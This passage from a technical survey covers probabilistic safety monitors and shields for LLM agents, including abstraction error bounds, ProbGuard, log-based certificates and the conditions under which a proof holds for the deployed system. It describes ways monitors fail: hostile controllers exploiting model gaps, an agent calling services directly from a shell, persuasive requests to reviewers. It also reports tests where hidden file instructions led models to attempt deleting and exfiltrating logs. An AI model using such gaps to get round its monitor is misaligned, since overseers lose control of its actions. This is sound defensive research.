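A designer can repair the model by giving each merged state a range of probabilities that covers all its concrete states. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) compares this with averaging. Its example merges two concrete states, q and r. Under one action, q leads to a state s with probability 0.1, while r never leads there.

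| Method | Probability of moving from the merged state to s | Does the result bound the true probability of reaching the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.05 | No |
| Interval | Anywhere from 0 to 0.1 | Yes |
| Game | 0.1 or 0, depending on whether an opponent picks q or r | Yes |

The average can be too high or too low. The second method produces an interval Markov decision process, in which an imaginary adversary picks any probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the true value for every merged concrete state lies between the values given by the adversary's worst and best choices. A robust Markov decision process is more general because the set of probability distributions it gives each state and action need not be defined by intervals.

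The third method is a game in which an opponent picks one of the merged concrete states and the controller then picks an action. This separates the choices that exist in the real system from those that merging created. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), which describes a widely used verification tool, treating both kinds alike leads to very loose bounds. If the game's bounds are still too far apart, Storm refines the abstraction, much like the refinement loop for "never" claims.

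The separation matters when the designer wants to know how much a good choice of actions can reduce the risk. It does not affect an upper bound on the harm the worst controller can cause, because the controller and the opponent then both try to cause harm.

The game has the drawback that Reissig and colleagues identified in controllers without probabilities. The best action may depend on which concrete state the opponent picked, but the monitor receives only the abstract state. The interval method avoids this because its policy chooses one action for the whole merged state.

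In the file example, the probability interval for a wrongful deletion after an approval runs from 0 to 1. This is no more informative than the two possible results in the existential abstraction, and any threshold below 1 forces the monitor to refuse some deletions that a human approved. Adding the predicate "the approval matches the selected file" fixes this by making the probability 0 in one abstract state and 1 in the other. Selecting a file still needs a wide interval, since selecting A may lead to a match or a mismatch. But the monitor can refuse the deletion after a mismatch, so this uncertainty doesn't increase the risk.

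Schmidt and colleagues also look for good groupings automatically, by finding combinations of facts that are enough to make a state safe or dangerous. On several standard test problems, these small models produced nearly optimal policies, and the game version performed best. However, the method first has to solve the full model, which a designer can't do for an agent's environment. They also found that groupings from a small version of a problem often carry over to larger versions, which may be the more useful result here.

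### The error bound for approximate merging

If the merged states behave almost alike, the designer can keep a single probability for each step and add a margin for the error. The margin depends on the L1 distance between the real and the modeled probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute differences. Let Q be the model's probabilities and α the abstraction map, and suppose that for every concrete state x and every permitted action u,

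Σ_z′ |P(z′ | x, u) − Q(z′ | α(x), u)| ≤ η.

For example, a tool call may succeed with probability 0.94 and time out with probability 0.06, while the model's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so P's total excess on some outcomes equals its total shortfall on the others. The total excess is therefore at most η/2.

Let hₜ(x) be the highest probability of harm within t steps that a controller can cause from x in the real system, and gₜ(z) the same for the model. Let eₜ be the largest gap between hₜ(x) and gₜ(α(x)) over all x. With no steps left, the two agree, so e₀ = 0. With t + 1 steps left, the gap for a given action is

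Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, u) [hₜ(x′) − gₜ(α(x′))] + Σ_z′ [P(z′ | x, u) − Q(z′ | α(x), u)] gₜ(z′).

The first sum is an average of gaps with t steps left, so its size is at most eₜ. The second is at most η/2, because gₜ is always between 0 and 1. Choosing the worst action in both the system and the model can't make the gap larger than the largest gap for any one action. Hence eₜ₊₁ ≤ eₜ + η/2, and after T steps

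e_T ≤ Tη/2.

With η = 0.02 and T = 10, the margin is 0.10. If the designer proves on the model that the probability of harm is at most 0.03, the proof guarantees only that it is at most 0.13 in the real system, and most of that bound comes from merging states.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a slightly tighter bound, 1 − (1 − η/2)ᵀ in this notation, and some systems reach it exactly. The bound has the same form as the one Dalrymple and colleagues offer for an uncertain world model. For ten steps it is 0.096 instead of 0.10, but for 300 tool calls it is 0.95, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. Keeping the margin at 0.10 over 300 calls would require η below about 0.0007.

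The bound requires every merged concrete state to be close to the model; closeness on average is not enough. In the file example, the model gives a deletion a 0.10 chance of harm, but the chance in the mismatched state is 1. The distance is therefore 1.8, and the possible error after one step is 0.9.

Small differences between neighboring states can also add up. Spork and colleagues describe a chain in which each state differs only slightly from the next, but the first can never reach a particular outcome and the last always does. A procedure that repeatedly merges similar pairs could put the whole chain into one abstract state. Bian and Abate warn that a weaker definition of closeness in the literature has a related flaw, and that the error under it can approach 1 within two steps.

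### Runs without a time limit

If a run can last forever, a small error at each step can change the result completely. Suppose an agent polls a build server, and polling never causes harm in the model, but each real poll has a 0.001 probability of triggering a harmful retry. The model's error is only 0.001 per poll, but an agent that polls forever will cause harm with probability 1.

A designer can avoid this by never merging a state from which harm is impossible with one from which it is possible. For a fixed controller, Spork and colleagues then give the bound

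(η/2) × E[N],

where E[N] is the average number of steps until the run reaches either harm or a state from which harm is impossible. If runs take four steps on average to reach such a point and η is 0.02, the margin is 0.04, even though some runs take much longer. For a monitor, this is a reason to give tasks a definite end, after which the agent has no more access.

The controller can still weaken this bound by repeatedly choosing harmless but useless tool calls, which make N larger. The designer therefore needs a limit on E[N] that holds for every controller the monitor allows. A cap on the number of tool calls gives such a limit, as long as the agent's earlier actions can't cause harm after the cap is reached.

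### Risks that are acceptable one at a time

Even with exact probabilities, a monitor that judges each action separately may let the total probability of harm exceed the overall limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues show this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) for δ-shields, a common kind of probabilistic shield. A δ-shield blocks any action that raises the lowest achievable probability of harm by more than a set factor.

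Their counterexample amounts to a task with three steps. In each of the first two, the agent can take either a shortcut that causes harm with probability 0.1 or a slower route with no risk. The third step always carries a risk of 0.1. The limit on overall risk is 0.2.

At either of the first two steps, the lowest achievable probability of harm is 0.1. If the agent takes the shortcut and is careful afterwards, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A δ-shield that allows up to twice the minimum therefore permits the shortcut both times. But an agent that takes both shortcuts causes harm with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

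The agent may take one shortcut but not two, so the right decision at the second step depends on whether the agent took a shortcut at the first. The monitor must either record whether it did or have a predicate for it in its abstract state.

In one experiment, on power management for a battery-driven device, an unshielded agent reached a bad state with probability 0.479. A δ-shield permitted all of the agent's actions, so the probability stayed at 0.479 whether the limit was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2. The researchers also built a shield from recorded behavior, checking the overall probability at each stage of construction. Under the same three limits, this shield kept the probability to 0.010, 0.050 and 0.097, and it permitted between 79% and 91% of the agent's actions. A classical shield, which accepts no avoidable risk, permitted 77%.

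### No monitor is both safe and maximally permissive

For "never" claims, there is always a single most permissive safe monitor. Heck and colleagues prove that such a monitor is not guaranteed for any probability limit strictly between 0 and 1.

Take a limit of 0.5 and a tool that returns one of two results, "left" or "right", with equal probability. After either result, the agent can stop or do something that is certain to cause harm. Consider four controllers:

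| After "left" | After "right" | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 0 | Yes |
| Harmful action | Stop | 0.5 | Yes |
| Stop | Harmful action | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harmful action | Harmful action | 1 | No |

A maximally permissive monitor must not interfere with the second or third controller, so it has to permit the harmful action after "left" for the second and after "right" for the third. But then it also permits everything the fourth controller does. The tool returns only one result in each run, so the monitor never observes what the controller would have done after the other result.

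One monitor can safely permit the harmful action after "left" and another can safely permit it after "right", but a monitor that permits it after both is unsafe, so the designer has to pick one. This conflict can't arise with "never" claims. Heck and colleagues call a safe monitor saturated if permitting any further controller would make it unsafe, and there are usually many saturated monitors.

They build such monitors gradually from logged runs, adding a permission only if the overall probability of harm stays within the limit. It is safe to update the monitor between runs but not during one. In the example, a monitor that updates during the run would allow the harmful action after "left" because it has not yet allowed it after "right". In another run, it would allow the action after "right" because it has not yet allowed it after "left", so the overall probability of harm would again be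 1.

In many of the tests, monitors that remembered the run so far could permit considerably more actions than monitors without memory. In the corridor task with a limit of 0.1, for instance, memory raised one agent's share of permitted actions from 2% to 20%. But on the power-management task, the simpler monitors did as well or better because they need fewer logged examples.

All of this assumes that the designer knows the full Markov decision process. Heck and colleagues leave to future work the case where the designer has only a merged model.

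### A violation budget on merged states

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute a shield on a finite abstraction of a robust Markov decision process and ask when the shield's guarantee holds for the full model.

The shield starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of harm. When the controller proposes an action, it also assigns a budget to each abstract state that might come next. A bad state must get a budget of 1, and no state may get less than an upper bound on the probability of harm that is unavoidable from there. The shield permits the action if the average assigned budget is no more than the current budget under every distribution in the set.

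In the task with two shortcuts, the budget starts at 0.2. If the agent takes the first shortcut, the harmful outcome uses up 0.1 × 1, which leaves a budget of at most (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.11, for the second step. A second shortcut needs at least 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the agent takes the slow route first, the budget is still 0.2, so the shield allows the shortcut at the second step.

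The budget also avoids the problem with the "left" and "right" results. The controller can assign a budget of 1 to one result and 0 to the other, which declares in advance where it will take the risk. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the shields in that proof receive no such declaration. A language model that only proposes tool calls doesn't provide this declaration either, so the monitor would have to divide the budget by its own rule and would then block some controllers that are within the limit.

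Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound for the full model if any two merged states meet these conditions:

1. They have the same labels, which are the facts the specification mentions.
2. They have the same actions available.
3. For every action, they have the same set of probability distributions over the next abstract states.

These are the conditions for probabilistic bisimulation, but with sets of distributions in place of single ones, which makes them much easier to meet. If two servers fail with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0201, the designer can assign both the interval from 0.01 to 0.03 and merge them. The guarantee then covers both servers, because the adversary could have chosen either server's real probability.

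The shield is also optimal if, in addition, each history of abstract states and actions corresponds to only one concrete history. Optimal means that for every safe policy, the shield admits a policy that earns as much reward. If the shield uses only an approximate bound on the unavoidable harm, the result is near-optimal. The file example fails the extra condition, because after "something approved" either file may be the approved one. A safe policy might delete in only some of those concrete states, and a shield that receives only the abstract state can't certify it. A designer who merges states this way can therefore keep the safety guarantee but should expect the monitor to block useful actions.

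The researchers tested the shield on two versions each of Pacman, a media-streaming task and a grid world with bombs. They estimated the sets of probabilities using 10 to 20,000 simulated samples per state and action, with 95% confidence overall. For comparison, they built shields from the single most likely value of each probability.

The shields based on sets met the required safety level whenever the researchers could build them. Those based on single values often missed it with small and moderate samples, although their agents frequently earned high rewards. In one version of Pacman, too few samples made the sets so wide that no shield could meet the required level. As the samples grew, the agents' rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

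The measured safety levels come from only 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, too few to detect a small excess over the limit. The proof is stronger evidence, but it assumes that the true probabilities lie within the estimated sets. In these experiments, a simulator could supply samples for every state and action, including dangerous ones, but the designer of a deployed agent may have only logs of the actions earlier controllers took.

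## Models estimated from agent logs

An agent's logs record what it did and what happened next, so a designer can count how often each situation led to another. These counts reflect both the environment's responses and the agent's choices. A designer can model both together or only the environment's responses, and that choice determines whether the model is still valid when the agent changes.

ProbGuard estimates the agent's choices and the environment's responses together. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Pro2Guard* and revised it in 2026. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* includes no other study of probabilistic safety. Baheri and Wei estimate only the environment's responses and bound the probability of harm for every controller used with their monitor.

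### One chain for the agent and its environment

ProbGuard turns each recorded run into a sequence of abstract states, each defined by which predicates are true. For a household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended, the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. ProbGuard then counts how often each abstract state follows another and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, which is a Markov decision process without a choice of actions. The chain therefore has a single probability for the step from z to z′, whatever action the agent took.

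With raw counts, a step that never occurred gets a probability of zero, so a harm absent from the logs would look impossible. ProbGuard therefore uses Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant c to the count of every possible step. If the logs contain n(z) steps from z, of which n(z, z′) lead to z′, and z has v possible successors, the estimate is

P̂(z′ | z) = (n(z, z′) + c) / (n(z) + cv).

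The designer specifies which steps are possible. Suppose the logs contain 28 steps from a state with three possible successors, with counts of 20, 8 and 0. Adding c = 1 to each count gives estimates of 21/31, 9/31 and 1/31. The last estimate keeps the unobserved step in the model, but its size comes from the choice of c rather than from any observation of that step.

While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the estimated probability of staying safe from the current abstract state. If that probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard stops the agent, prompts the user, or has the language model reconsider. In an example from the first version, the harm is a metal fork in a running microwave. The estimated probability of harm is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is inside. With a limit of 0.05 on the probability of harm, the monitor intervenes two steps before the harm.

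### The price of early warnings

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated driving, where the harms were collisions and traffic law violations. The first version of the paper reports how early the monitor warned, and the revision adds its false alarm rate on safe runs. The revision also redefines the threshold, so θ = 0.7 now corresponds to an estimated risk of 0.3.

| The monitor warns when estimated risk exceeds | Scenarios with a warning | Seconds before the violation | False alarms on safe runs |
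|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (θ = 0.7) | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to 38.66 | 100% |
| 0.5 (θ = 0.5) | 7 of 7 | 0.01 to 23.02 | 75% |
| 0.7 (θ = 0.3) | 1 of 7 | 0.35 | 0% |

The warning figures and the false-alarm figures come from different versions of the paper, so they may not describe exactly the same learned models. Together, they suggest that the monitor warned early only at settings where it also raised many false alarms. The revision recommends θ = 0.3 as a practical setting, but at the equivalent setting in the first version, the monitor warned in only one scenario, about a third of a second ahead.

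In one scenario, a difficult left turn, the estimated probability of a collision was 47% when the car was almost stationary with nobody ahead, 42% when it was moving with nobody ahead, and 57% when a vehicle with priority was ahead. A monitor that warns at a risk of 30% or higher would warn in all three states, so the warning would carry little information about what the car is doing.

In the household test, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini carried out tasks in a simulator. A run can count as both unsafe and completed.

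| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| ProbGuard stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| ProbGuard stops the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| ProbGuard stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| ProbGuard stops the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| ProbGuard has the model reconsider, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| AgentSpec's fixed rules (first version only) | 19.79% | 59.38% |

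The safest setting prevented most of the harm but also stopped the agent from completing more than four fifths of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Having the model reconsider was a better compromise. AgentSpec's rules, which don't predict anything, prevented more harm and let the agent complete more tasks than ProbGuard did with θ = 0.5 in stopping mode. In this test, prediction made the agent safer than fixed rules did only at strict thresholds, where the agent completed fewer tasks.

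### The sample-size guarantee and a change of agent

Wang and colleagues prove that, given enough traces, there is at least a 1 − δ probability that the learned chain's probability of staying safe is within ε of the true chain's. The number of traces needed depends on how much small single-step errors can grow over a run.

Suppose that at each step a process causes harm with probability 0.0001, finishes safely with probability 0.0001, and otherwise stays where it is. The process eventually causes harm in half of all runs. If the estimates are 0.00005 for harm and 0.00015 for finishing safely, each is off by only 0.00005, but the estimated probability of eventual harm is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

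For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the household chains need between 530 and 100,000 traces. The driving chains, like the example above, would need an impractical number of traces for the guarantee with smoothing, because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. For driving, the researchers therefore use raw frequencies, which require only 185 to 1,016 traces but give a weaker guarantee and treat unobserved steps as impossible.

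Wang and colleagues used 30 traces per scenario in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the monitors they tested. They acknowledge this and present the results as evidence that a monitor can be useful with far fewer traces than a formal guarantee requires.

Even with enough traces, the guarantee concerns the chain that produced them. If π(u | z) is how often the agent takes action u in abstract state z, that chain's probabilities are

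P(z′ | z) = Σᵤ π(u | z) P(z′ | z, u).

The learned chain goes out of date when a new language model, a new prompt or an attacker's instructions change π, as does the 0.10 estimated for deletions in the file example. In the microwave example, the estimate of 0.34 depends on how often past agents switched the microwave on, but an agent that follows an instruction to heat the fork is almost certain to switch it on. After such a change, the guarantee bounds the error only relative to the old system. A warning can have a similar effect by changing what the agent proposes next. Wang and colleagues point out that the guarantee also doesn't cover errors from predicates that omit relevant history.

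Some evidence suggests that a learned chain can remain accurate when the agent changes. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) fitted a similar chain, with five risk levels from "safe" to "violated", to runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. On the same scenarios, the probability of going directly from "mild" to "violated" was 11.9% for Sonnet and 11.6% for Claude Haiku, a smaller model. This suggests that the tasks and tools may matter more than the choice of model. However, the comparison included only 19 Haiku runs and no attacks, and both models come from the same company.

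The type of task made a much larger difference. Starting from the "mild" level, the estimated probability of a violation within five steps was 85% in communication tasks and below 5% in system administration and debugging. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, "mild" looked more dangerous than "critical" (46% against 30%), so they fitted a separate chain for each type of task.

The resulting monitor caught 94.7% of violations, with false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. Much of this success probably comes from information about the type of task. All the communication runs and 80% of the data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3 to 4% of the other runs. Across the whole data set, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the start would catch 97% of violations, with false alarms on 12% of safe runs.

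In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes updating the model continuously as the agent works. AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process from the agent's actions and their results, and uses the verification tool Storm to repeatedly recompute quantities such as the probability of success. The paper's example is RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent. After forming a hypothesis, RepairAgent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%.

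An updated model can show that an agent has started repeating steps without making progress, so that a supervisor can stop it. The model offers less protection against irreversible harm, because its estimates reflect a new behavior only after the agent has shown it. Koohestani notes that this kind of verification can't prove anything about paths that haven't occurred. AgentGuard is also a proof of concept with hand-defined states, so its value as a safety monitor is still unknown.

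### Four assumptions behind a bound for every controller

Baheri and Wei leave the agent's habits out of the model. They estimate P(z′ | z, u), the probability that the environment responds to action u in abstract state z by moving to z′. They then compute the highest probability of harm that any controller could cause with the actions the monitor permits. This requires four assumptions:

1. **Markov assumption.** It holds for the abstract states, even though the controller may use the whole transcript to choose its actions.
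2. **Irreversibility.** Once the system is in a bad state, it stays in one.
3. **Safe stop.** In every state that isn't already bad, the monitor permits an action called HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the run safely.
4. **Controller independence.** The environment's response depends on the abstract state and the action, but not on which controller chose the action.

Irreversibility is easy to satisfy, because the designer can include a predicate that records whether harm has ever occurred. A safe stop is less certain. In the clean-up example, once file B is in the temporary folder without approval, stopping the agent doesn't prevent the nightly job from deleting it.

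Controller independence is plausible for a file system, which carries out the same deletion for any agent, but more doubtful for people. Suppose one action is "ask the reviewer for approval", and the logs come from an agent that wrote plain requests. A more persuasive agent might get approval more often for the same action in the same abstract state. The designer would then have to either include the relevant features of the request in the action or the state, or treat the reviewer's answer as completely unpredictable.

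The designer must also supply a set K of all the results that could follow each combination of abstract state and action. The designer doesn't need to know their probabilities, which are estimated from the logs. Adding an impossible result to K only loosens the bound, but omitting a possible one invalidates the guarantee. An over-approximation without probabilities must also include every possible result.

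### From counts to a certificate

Standard formulas for bounding the error in the estimated probabilities assume a fixed number of samples, but in an agent's logs this number can depend on the results. For example, if an agent repeats an unreliable call until it succeeds, the number of recorded calls depends on when the first success occurs.

Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by choosing a number n₀ for each state-action pair before examining the logs. They use the first n₀ results and discard the rest. If there are fewer than n₀, they treat the probabilities as unknown and allow any distribution over K.

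Otherwise, they allow every distribution over K whose L1 distance from the measured frequencies is at most

β = √((2/n₀) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)),

where k is the number of results in K, R is the number of combinations of state and action with more than one possible result, and δ is the permitted probability that any of these sets misses the true distribution. With 2 possible results, 1,000 samples, 100 combinations and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.13. Halving it takes four times as many samples. With 10 possible results instead of 2, it rises to about 0.17.

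As with merged states, the probability of harm can rise by at most half the L1 distance, so a distance of 0.13 allows a rise of about 0.064. If 20 of 1,000 calls led to harm, the measured frequency is 0.02, and the calculation uses 0.084.

To bound the risk over a whole run, let W₀(z) be 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere. With t steps left, W is still 1 in bad states and 0 after a safe stop. In every other state,

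Wₜ(z) = maxᵤ max_q Σ_z′ q(z′) Wₜ₋₁(z′),

where u ranges over the permitted actions and q over the allowed distributions for z and u. The formula thus takes the worst controller and the worst probabilities that the logs don't exclude. To find the worst q, it is enough to move up to β/2 of the probability from the least dangerous results to the most dangerous one.

Suppose the overall limit on harm is 0.10. The call in the example has a bound of 0.084, so the monitor can permit it once. For two such calls, the bound is 1 − (1 − 0.084)², or about 0.16, so the monitor can't permit both.

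The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, Wₜ(z) is at least the true probability of harm for every state, every number of steps up to the limit, and every controller that the monitor restricts. The proof first shows that all the sets contain the true distributions with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, the bound follows by induction on the number of steps, because each step allows for the worst action and the worst distribution.

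The 5% chance of error is the chance that the logs are misleading, which doesn't depend on the controller. A developer can therefore replace the language model later without new logs or a new calculation, as long as the environment, tools, permissions, predicates and definition of harm stay the same. For a certificate with a limit of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the overall probability of harm, including the chance of misleading logs, is at most 0.10.

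The designer can also use the same logs to choose which actions to permit, because the statement about the sets holds whatever the monitor permits. Baheri and Wei's procedure starts by permitting every action, then forbids one at a time until the certificate is within the limit. It gives priority to forbidding actions when doing so reduces the risk a lot and a competent agent rarely needs them. A monitor that permits only HALT always meets the limit, so the procedure always finds a certified monitor, although not necessarily the least restrictive one.

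### Hazards absent from the logs

Logs of a careful agent may contain no accidents. Baheri and Wei tested this case in their file-system sandbox with 4,000 logged runs by a scripted agent that always worked carefully. The logs contain neither of the two harmful routes. One was to gain write permission in the production directory before getting confirmation, and then write or delete. The other was to delete files elsewhere and then send data out.

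The researchers built five monitors from these logs and ran each against a controller that tried to cause harm. They repeated this 200 times and averaged the results. The sandbox has 96 relevant combinations of state and action.

| Monitor | Certified risk | Risk with the hostile controller | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimates as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Certifies only the agent in the logs | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
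| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian 95% bounds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

A competent agent completed 99% of its tasks under each of the five monitors. The monitor that treated the estimates as exact gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it certified zero risk, and the hostile controller caused harm every time. The certificate for the agent in the logs was correct about that agent but gave no protection against another one. ProbGuard's guarantee has the same limitation.

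Baheri and Wei's method allows any distribution over K for an action that never occurs in the logs, including one in which harm is certain. The monitor therefore blocks such an action if it could lead to harm, but can permit an unseen action whose possible results are all harmless, so it forbids far fewer combinations than the rule based on counts. The designer's lists of possible results protect against the unseen hazards, not the estimated probabilities.

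A recorded action may also have a harmful result that doesn't appear in the logs. Suppose a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and all 1,000 recorded calls were harmless. ProbGuard's smoothing with c = 1 estimates the probability of harm as 1/1,002, or about 0.001, but this is not an upper bound. With 100 combinations and δ = 0.05, Baheri and Wei's method allows a probability of up to 0.064.

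Their bound is much looser than necessary in this case. An exact binomial limit, with the same correction for 100 combinations, is about 0.008. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use such exact intervals for their shield. For rare harms, a designer with limited logs would probably do better with them too.

Neither method helps if the designer doesn't know that a result is possible. In the junction example, if K for "delete the folder" omits the loss of files elsewhere, observing more harmless deletions will not add it. The hostile controller in the sandbox test could not expose this kind of error, because the researchers wrote both the sandbox and the lists of results.

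A monitor that blocks unfamiliar actions also never collects the data that might show they are safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in programs that learn by trial and error. The method, like Baheri and Wei's, starts from a known list of possible steps with unknown probabilities. While the program learns, the method estimates these probabilities and recomputes the shield, by default every 1,000 episodes.

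They found that a cautious shield can keep the program on the first acceptable route it finds. To avoid this, the program takes a random action with probability 0.05 at each step, even if the shield would block it. In two of the five test environments, this led the program to better routes. In one of these, where the program had to pass checkpoints near a gravity well, its final policy was unsafe in 3.9% of episodes, compared with 99.2% for a program without a shield.

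An agent with access to real files can't safely take random actions, since a single one could do irreversible damage. A designer could have the agent take them in a sandbox instead, if the sandbox responds as the real system would. Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating probabilities, and only one, which isn't the default, comes with a guarantee for a finite amount of data.

### Tests with known probabilities and with language models

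Baheri and Wei checked a certificate against the true risk on a grid of 49 cells in which they knew all the probabilities. The agent must travel between opposite corners in at most 16 steps without entering the nine cells in the middle, and its moves slip with probability 0.16. The limit on harm is 0.10. Without a monitor, the worst controller causes harm almost every time.

The experiment built 200 monitors, each from a separately generated set of logs. Half the sets had 2,500 episodes each, and half had 12,000. In all 200 cases, the true worst-case risk was below both the certificate and the limit.

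| Logged episodes | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| 12,000 | 0.074 | 0.008 |

The true risk is higher with more data because the certified monitor can then permit more actions. Even with 12,000 episodes, the certified risk is about nine times the true risk, partly because of the rule that discards surplus samples. For one monitor built from that many episodes, the rule raised the share of forbidden combinations from 25.5% to 50.5%.

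In the file-system sandbox, the researchers then ran seven controllers behind a single monitor built from the scripted agent's logs. The controllers were the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models, with each model run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of these a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the monitor, the share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from 0 to 84.7% across controllers. With the monitor, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm.

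The largest model, at its less random setting, caused harm only when under attack, in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The monitor blocked the 39 deletions that the attacks led the model to attempt, and the share of successful episodes stayed at 55.3%. With the monitor, a smaller model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. It had been changing permissions before getting confirmation, and when the monitor blocked this and prompted the model again, it went back and got confirmation. The smallest model, at its less random setting, always started with a forbidden call. With the monitor it caused no harm, but it never completed the task.

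These language models have only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and are far less capable than the best models of 2026. This matters less than it would in an ordinary safety test, because the theorem covers even the worst controller. The theorem already predicts zero harmful episodes in an environment that meets its assumptions, and the researchers designed both environments themselves. The experiments therefore show that the method works as intended when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for real tools, where a more capable model might also find a way around the monitor.

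### Testing the Markov assumption

The designer can check logs for violations of the Markov assumption. If the assumption holds, the result of an action in a given abstract state doesn't depend on the previous abstract state. For each state-action pair with enough data, Baheri and Wei test whether the results differ according to the previous abstract state.

| Model | Combinations tested | Combinations showing dependence on the past |
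|---|---|---|
| Grid | 160 | 0 |
| File-system sandbox | 15 | 0 |
| Sandbox without the confirmation predicate | 7 | 4 |

The test thus detected the missing predicate. But a model that passes may still be wrong, because the test covers only combinations that are common in the logs and only one kind of dependence on the past. When the researchers also took the previous action into account, they had too little data per combination to test any of them on the grid.

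Suppose the logged agent in the file example always deleted the approved file. Every recorded deletion after an approval is then harmless, whatever came before it. No test on these logs can reveal that it matters which file is deleted, although another agent could delete the wrong one. The test can therefore show that a set of predicates is inadequate, but never that it is adequate.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses a similar test before computing an agent's reliability from a fitted chain. It compares a chain based on the current state with one that also uses the previous state. It also checks whether the chain predicts how long runs take to succeed. If either check fails, the paper advises dividing the traces into groups before pooling their counts. This could help with logs like those of Dhodapkar and Pishori, where the type of task had a large effect.

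Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain failed a test of the Markov assumption. A version that also used the previous risk level predicted the next level correctly in 81.6% of cases, up from 75.3%, but the monitor based on it detected the same share of violations. A small dependence on the past may therefore be harmless for a warning system. It is a more serious problem for a bound that must hold for every controller, because a hostile controller can wait for the histories that make an action most dangerous.

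Baheri and Wei can allow for such dependence by adding a tolerance η to β, which raises the certificate by at most Tη/2 over T steps, as with the error from merging states. Over ten steps, η must be below 0.01 to keep this increase below 0.05. In the sandbox, the largest difference the test measured was 0.08, and chance alone could produce differences of up to about 0.20, so the test is far too imprecise to confirm that the dependence is small enough.

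If the test reveals a missing predicate, the designer can add it but then needs fresh logs for the certificate. The 95% confidence applies to predicates that the designer chose without using the certification data. Suppose a designer tries 20 sets of predicates on the same logs and keeps the one with the lowest certified risk. Each set has up to a 5% chance of a misleadingly low result, and choosing the lowest makes the designer more likely to keep such a set.

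Baheri and Wei therefore recommend developing the predicates on one set of logs and computing the certificate on another. A designer who lists all 20 candidates in advance can instead divide δ by 20. In the example with 1,000 samples, this correction raises β only from 0.13 to 0.15, but it doesn't cover predicates the designer thinks of after seeing the logs.

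## Connecting the proven model to the running agent

A proof about a model assumes that the monitor follows the model exactly, whether the proof rules out harm or bounds its probability. A deployed monitor is a program that receives text from a language model, works out which modeled action the text requests, looks up its record of the current state, and passes the call to a tool or refuses it. An error at any of these steps can let the agent cause the harm that the proof excludes.

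Gu and Zhu give four conditions under which safety in the model implies safety in the running system. Let x be the concrete state, M the abstract state in the monitor's record, and R a relation that links concrete states to the abstract states that describe them.

1. **Initial correspondence.** R links the initial concrete state to the monitor's initial record.
2. **Step simulation.** Suppose R links x to M. After an admitted call executes, or after the monitor records an outside event, R links the new concrete state to the updated record. After an internal step, such as reasoning or drafting, R links the new concrete state to the unchanged record.
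3. **Safety reflection.** If R links x to M and M is not a bad state, x is safe.
4. **Complete mediation.** Every step of the real system is an admitted call, a recorded event or an internal step. No consequential action executes before the monitor admits it, and every outside event reaches the monitor through an authenticated channel and matches an event that the model allows at that point.

The theorem is that if these conditions hold and the monitor is safe on the model, the running system never reaches an unsafe state. The proof uses the same induction as for simulation relations, except that the matching abstract state must be the one in the monitor's record, not just any state in the model, because the monitor bases its next decision on that record.

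None of the conditions is redundant, because for each one the table describes a system that violates only that condition and can reach an unsafe state.

| Missing condition | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Initial correspondence | The record starts with an approval that no human gave |
| Step simulation | The monitor records a call that deletes the production database as a deletion of the test copy |
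| Safety reflection | The list of bad states omits credential leaks |
| Complete mediation of actions | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell |
| Complete mediation of events | An incident freezes releases, but the monitor never receives that information and permits a release |

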